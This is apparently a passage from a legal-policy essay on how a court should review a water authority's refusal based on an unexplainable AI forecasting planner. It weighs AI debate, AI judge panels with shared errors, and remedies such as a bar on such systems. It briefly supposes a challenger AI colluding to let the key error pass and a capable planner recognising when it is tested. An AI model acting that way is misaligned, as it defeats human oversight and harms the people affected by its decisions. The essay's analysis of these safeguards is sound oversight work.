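Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% when the researchers hadn't given it any beliefs beforehand, but lowered the small model Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Better models have since replaced these, but the results are a good reason not to use whichever model is cheapest as the judge.

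Debate helps most when a debater can point to something the judge can check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) observes that experiments often involve judges who lack decisive evidence. If the second system pointed out that the planner had ignored the new stream, the judge could look at a map, but if it argued that the planner had misapplied a concept no hydrologist has learned, she would understand neither system's argument.

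A dishonest debater could also build an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents new rules that avoid the problem for questions that break down into smaller ones in a sufficiently stable way, which roughly means that small errors in the parts don't overturn the answer. An earlier set of rules from 2025 does the same but is more complicated. The farmer's question probably isn't stable enough, because slight errors about rain, snow and soil could easily add up to five units.

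### Shared errors and collusion

Suppose the second system agrees that the river will supply 100 units. Its agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because AI systems often make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was right 89.61% of the time when judging whether answers were correct, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the combined verdict of three stronger models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors that another system had made. The researchers counted an answer as an error when it differed from a reference label, and a few of those labels may have been wrong.

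*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures the correlation between errors on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (always coinciding). Copies of the Qwen3 models scored between 0.944 and 0.972 on one test, and copies of MiniMax models between 0.664 and 0.706. By a standard formula, n voters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. Nine copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.05 independent voters at a correlation of 0.95, and about 1.4 at 0.68. Mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent.

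Mixing different models in a panel can still help. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven copies of one model, members of a minority with the right answer gave it up during discussion in 16.5% of cases, and members of a minority with the wrong answer corrected it in 8.6%. In panels of different models with different personas, minority members gave up right answers in 11.1% of cases and corrected wrong ones in 27.8%.

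The judge should therefore ask how often the two planners have been wrong together. On 6 of 200 occasions in the invented record, the river supplied at least five units more than the planner forecast. The second planner's agreement would be weak evidence against the farmer if it had made the same mistake on 4 of those 6 occasions, and much stronger evidence if it had got all 6 right, though six cases are very few.

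Besides sharing errors by accident, two systems could collude, cooperating when the court needs them to compete. A challenger might attack only trivial mistakes and let the important one pass. Collusion is more likely if both systems are copies of one model, or if their developers rewarded them for settling disputes quickly.

To reduce the risk, the court could let the farmer choose a challenger from another developer, stop the authority from paying for it directly, and allow the two systems to communicate only through the court's record. It could also test the challenger on twenty old files into which a clerk had inserted errors. A challenger that missed most of them would be useless, but even one that found them all might not report the planner's real mistakes. The safest course is to use the challenger to find things people can check, and to give its unexplained opinion little weight.

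### What the court can order

A court can require fresh reasons if the authority had reasons that people can state and left them out. The court should specify what is missing, or the authority may send a longer letter that still omits it. The court shouldn't demand an explanation that nobody can give, because the authority or the planner might invent one.

A **human decision** is the better remedy if nobody exercised judgement on a question that required it. As in *Gadiya*, the court can send the case to a new official. It must also say whether that official may see the planner's forecast. An official who sees the forecast will probably adopt it, but withholding it may lead to a worse decision.

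If the decision depended on a claim nobody can follow, the court could require the authority to use a method humans can follow. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, as it did when developers trained models to write checkable answers. Courts normally leave the choice of method to the authority, so a judge would need to find a clear legal duty before ordering this.

The most drastic order is a ban on using such systems for a whole class of decisions. It would affect everyone on the river, most of whom aren't parties to the case.

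The judge may also refuse any remedy. English courts normally must do so if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the mistake. The authority will argue that the planner would forecast 100 again, but that argument relies on the forecast in dispute. The judge should ask for evidence from outside the planner. She may have some by the time of the hearing, because the gauge will have measured how much water came. She can use that measurement to decide whether sending the case back would do any good, but it can't make an unlawful decision lawful.

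### Whether to bar such systems

France has come closest to barring decisions by algorithms that the authority can't explain. In decision 2018-765 DC, its Constitutional Council upheld a law that let authorities make more individual decisions solely by algorithm, on the condition that the authority controls the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to her. An authority therefore can't base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

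This wouldn't necessarily stop the authority from using the planner. If the authority approved a fixed version in March and didn't let it change, the limit on self-revising systems wouldn't apply. The duty to explain is the bigger obstacle, since nobody could explain the forecast in detail. A French court would probably quash a refusal that the planner issued alone. But the rule covers only decisions based exclusively on an algorithm, so the authority would again rely on the official's signature.

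The best argument for a wider bar is that the other safeguards weaken as the systems improve. A more capable planner is better at recognising when it is being tested, harder for hydrologists to question and more tempting for officials to follow, so a court would have the least control over the systems where control matters most. The other remedies also help only people who sue, and most farmers who lose a crop can't afford to. A judge could enforce a bar without understanding the planner, and the bar would give authorities a reason to pay for methods that people can follow.

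The best argument against a bar is that bad forecasts hurt people too. If hydrologists are typically off by eight units and the planner by two, a bar would leave some farms without water they could have had and let others drain the river, and clear explanations wouldn't prevent that harm. A court would also struggle to say which systems it had barred, because reasoning that nobody can follow this month may have a readable version by next year. Some officials might keep using the planner unofficially and give human reasons for its results in their letters, which would be worse than admitting they had relied on it.

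The argument against a bar is stronger for river forecasts, which a gauge soon tests, than for predictions that a jailed defendant would have reoffended, which nothing may ever test. A narrow bar therefore makes sense. Nobody should lose something important because of a claim that no human can follow, no one can check and no later event can test. The bar should also cover value judgements such as the river's share. A legislature is better placed than a judge to write such rules for a whole country, but a judge can apply the same reasoning to the case in front of her.

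### The farmer's challenge

The refusal should not stand. The main dispute was whether the river would supply 100 units or 105. The authority answered by citing the planner's typical error, but the planner's record in similar disputes was more relevant. Nobody explained why the farm should bear the risk that the forecast was wrong.

If the court ordered fresh reasons, the river manager would have to explain the 30 units, and the authority would have to explain why it accepted a one-in-three risk of refusing water that was available. The farmer could challenge both explanations, but the authority might well refuse her again, and no one would understand the forecast any better.

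A human official making the decision would have both forecasts, their records and the range of 92 to 112 units that hydrologists can verify. He couldn't settle which forecast was right, but he could grant a licence that let the applicant pump only when the gauge showed 105, or reduce the river's share for one season because of her hardship. Either option would give her a real chance of some water.

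**A method humans can follow.** Suppose the simpler model forecasts 103 units. She would still be two units short, but the model's typical error is eight units, so it can't show whether there is enough water. She loses if the authority's rule is to protect the town and the fish when in doubt, and wins if applicants get the benefit of the doubt, though the river may then run low. The result would depend on a rule that everyone could understand, which is an improvement, but the forecast would be worse.

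If the court barred the authority from using the planner, the authority would have to decide without it. The applicant would probably get her licence if the authority's hydrologists agreed with hers. If they forecast 100, she would be refused, but with an explanation. In later years, everyone who uses the river would have to rely on less accurate forecasts.

The judge should quash the refusal and order the official to decide again himself, with fresh reasons for the parts that people can explain. She should let him use the planner if he first reruns it with the new stream included. He should state in his own words why the river gets 30 units, who should bear the risk of a wrong forecast, and whether a licence tied to the gauge would work. She should give him only days to decide, and let the farmer pump in the meantime whenever the gauge reads 105 or more.
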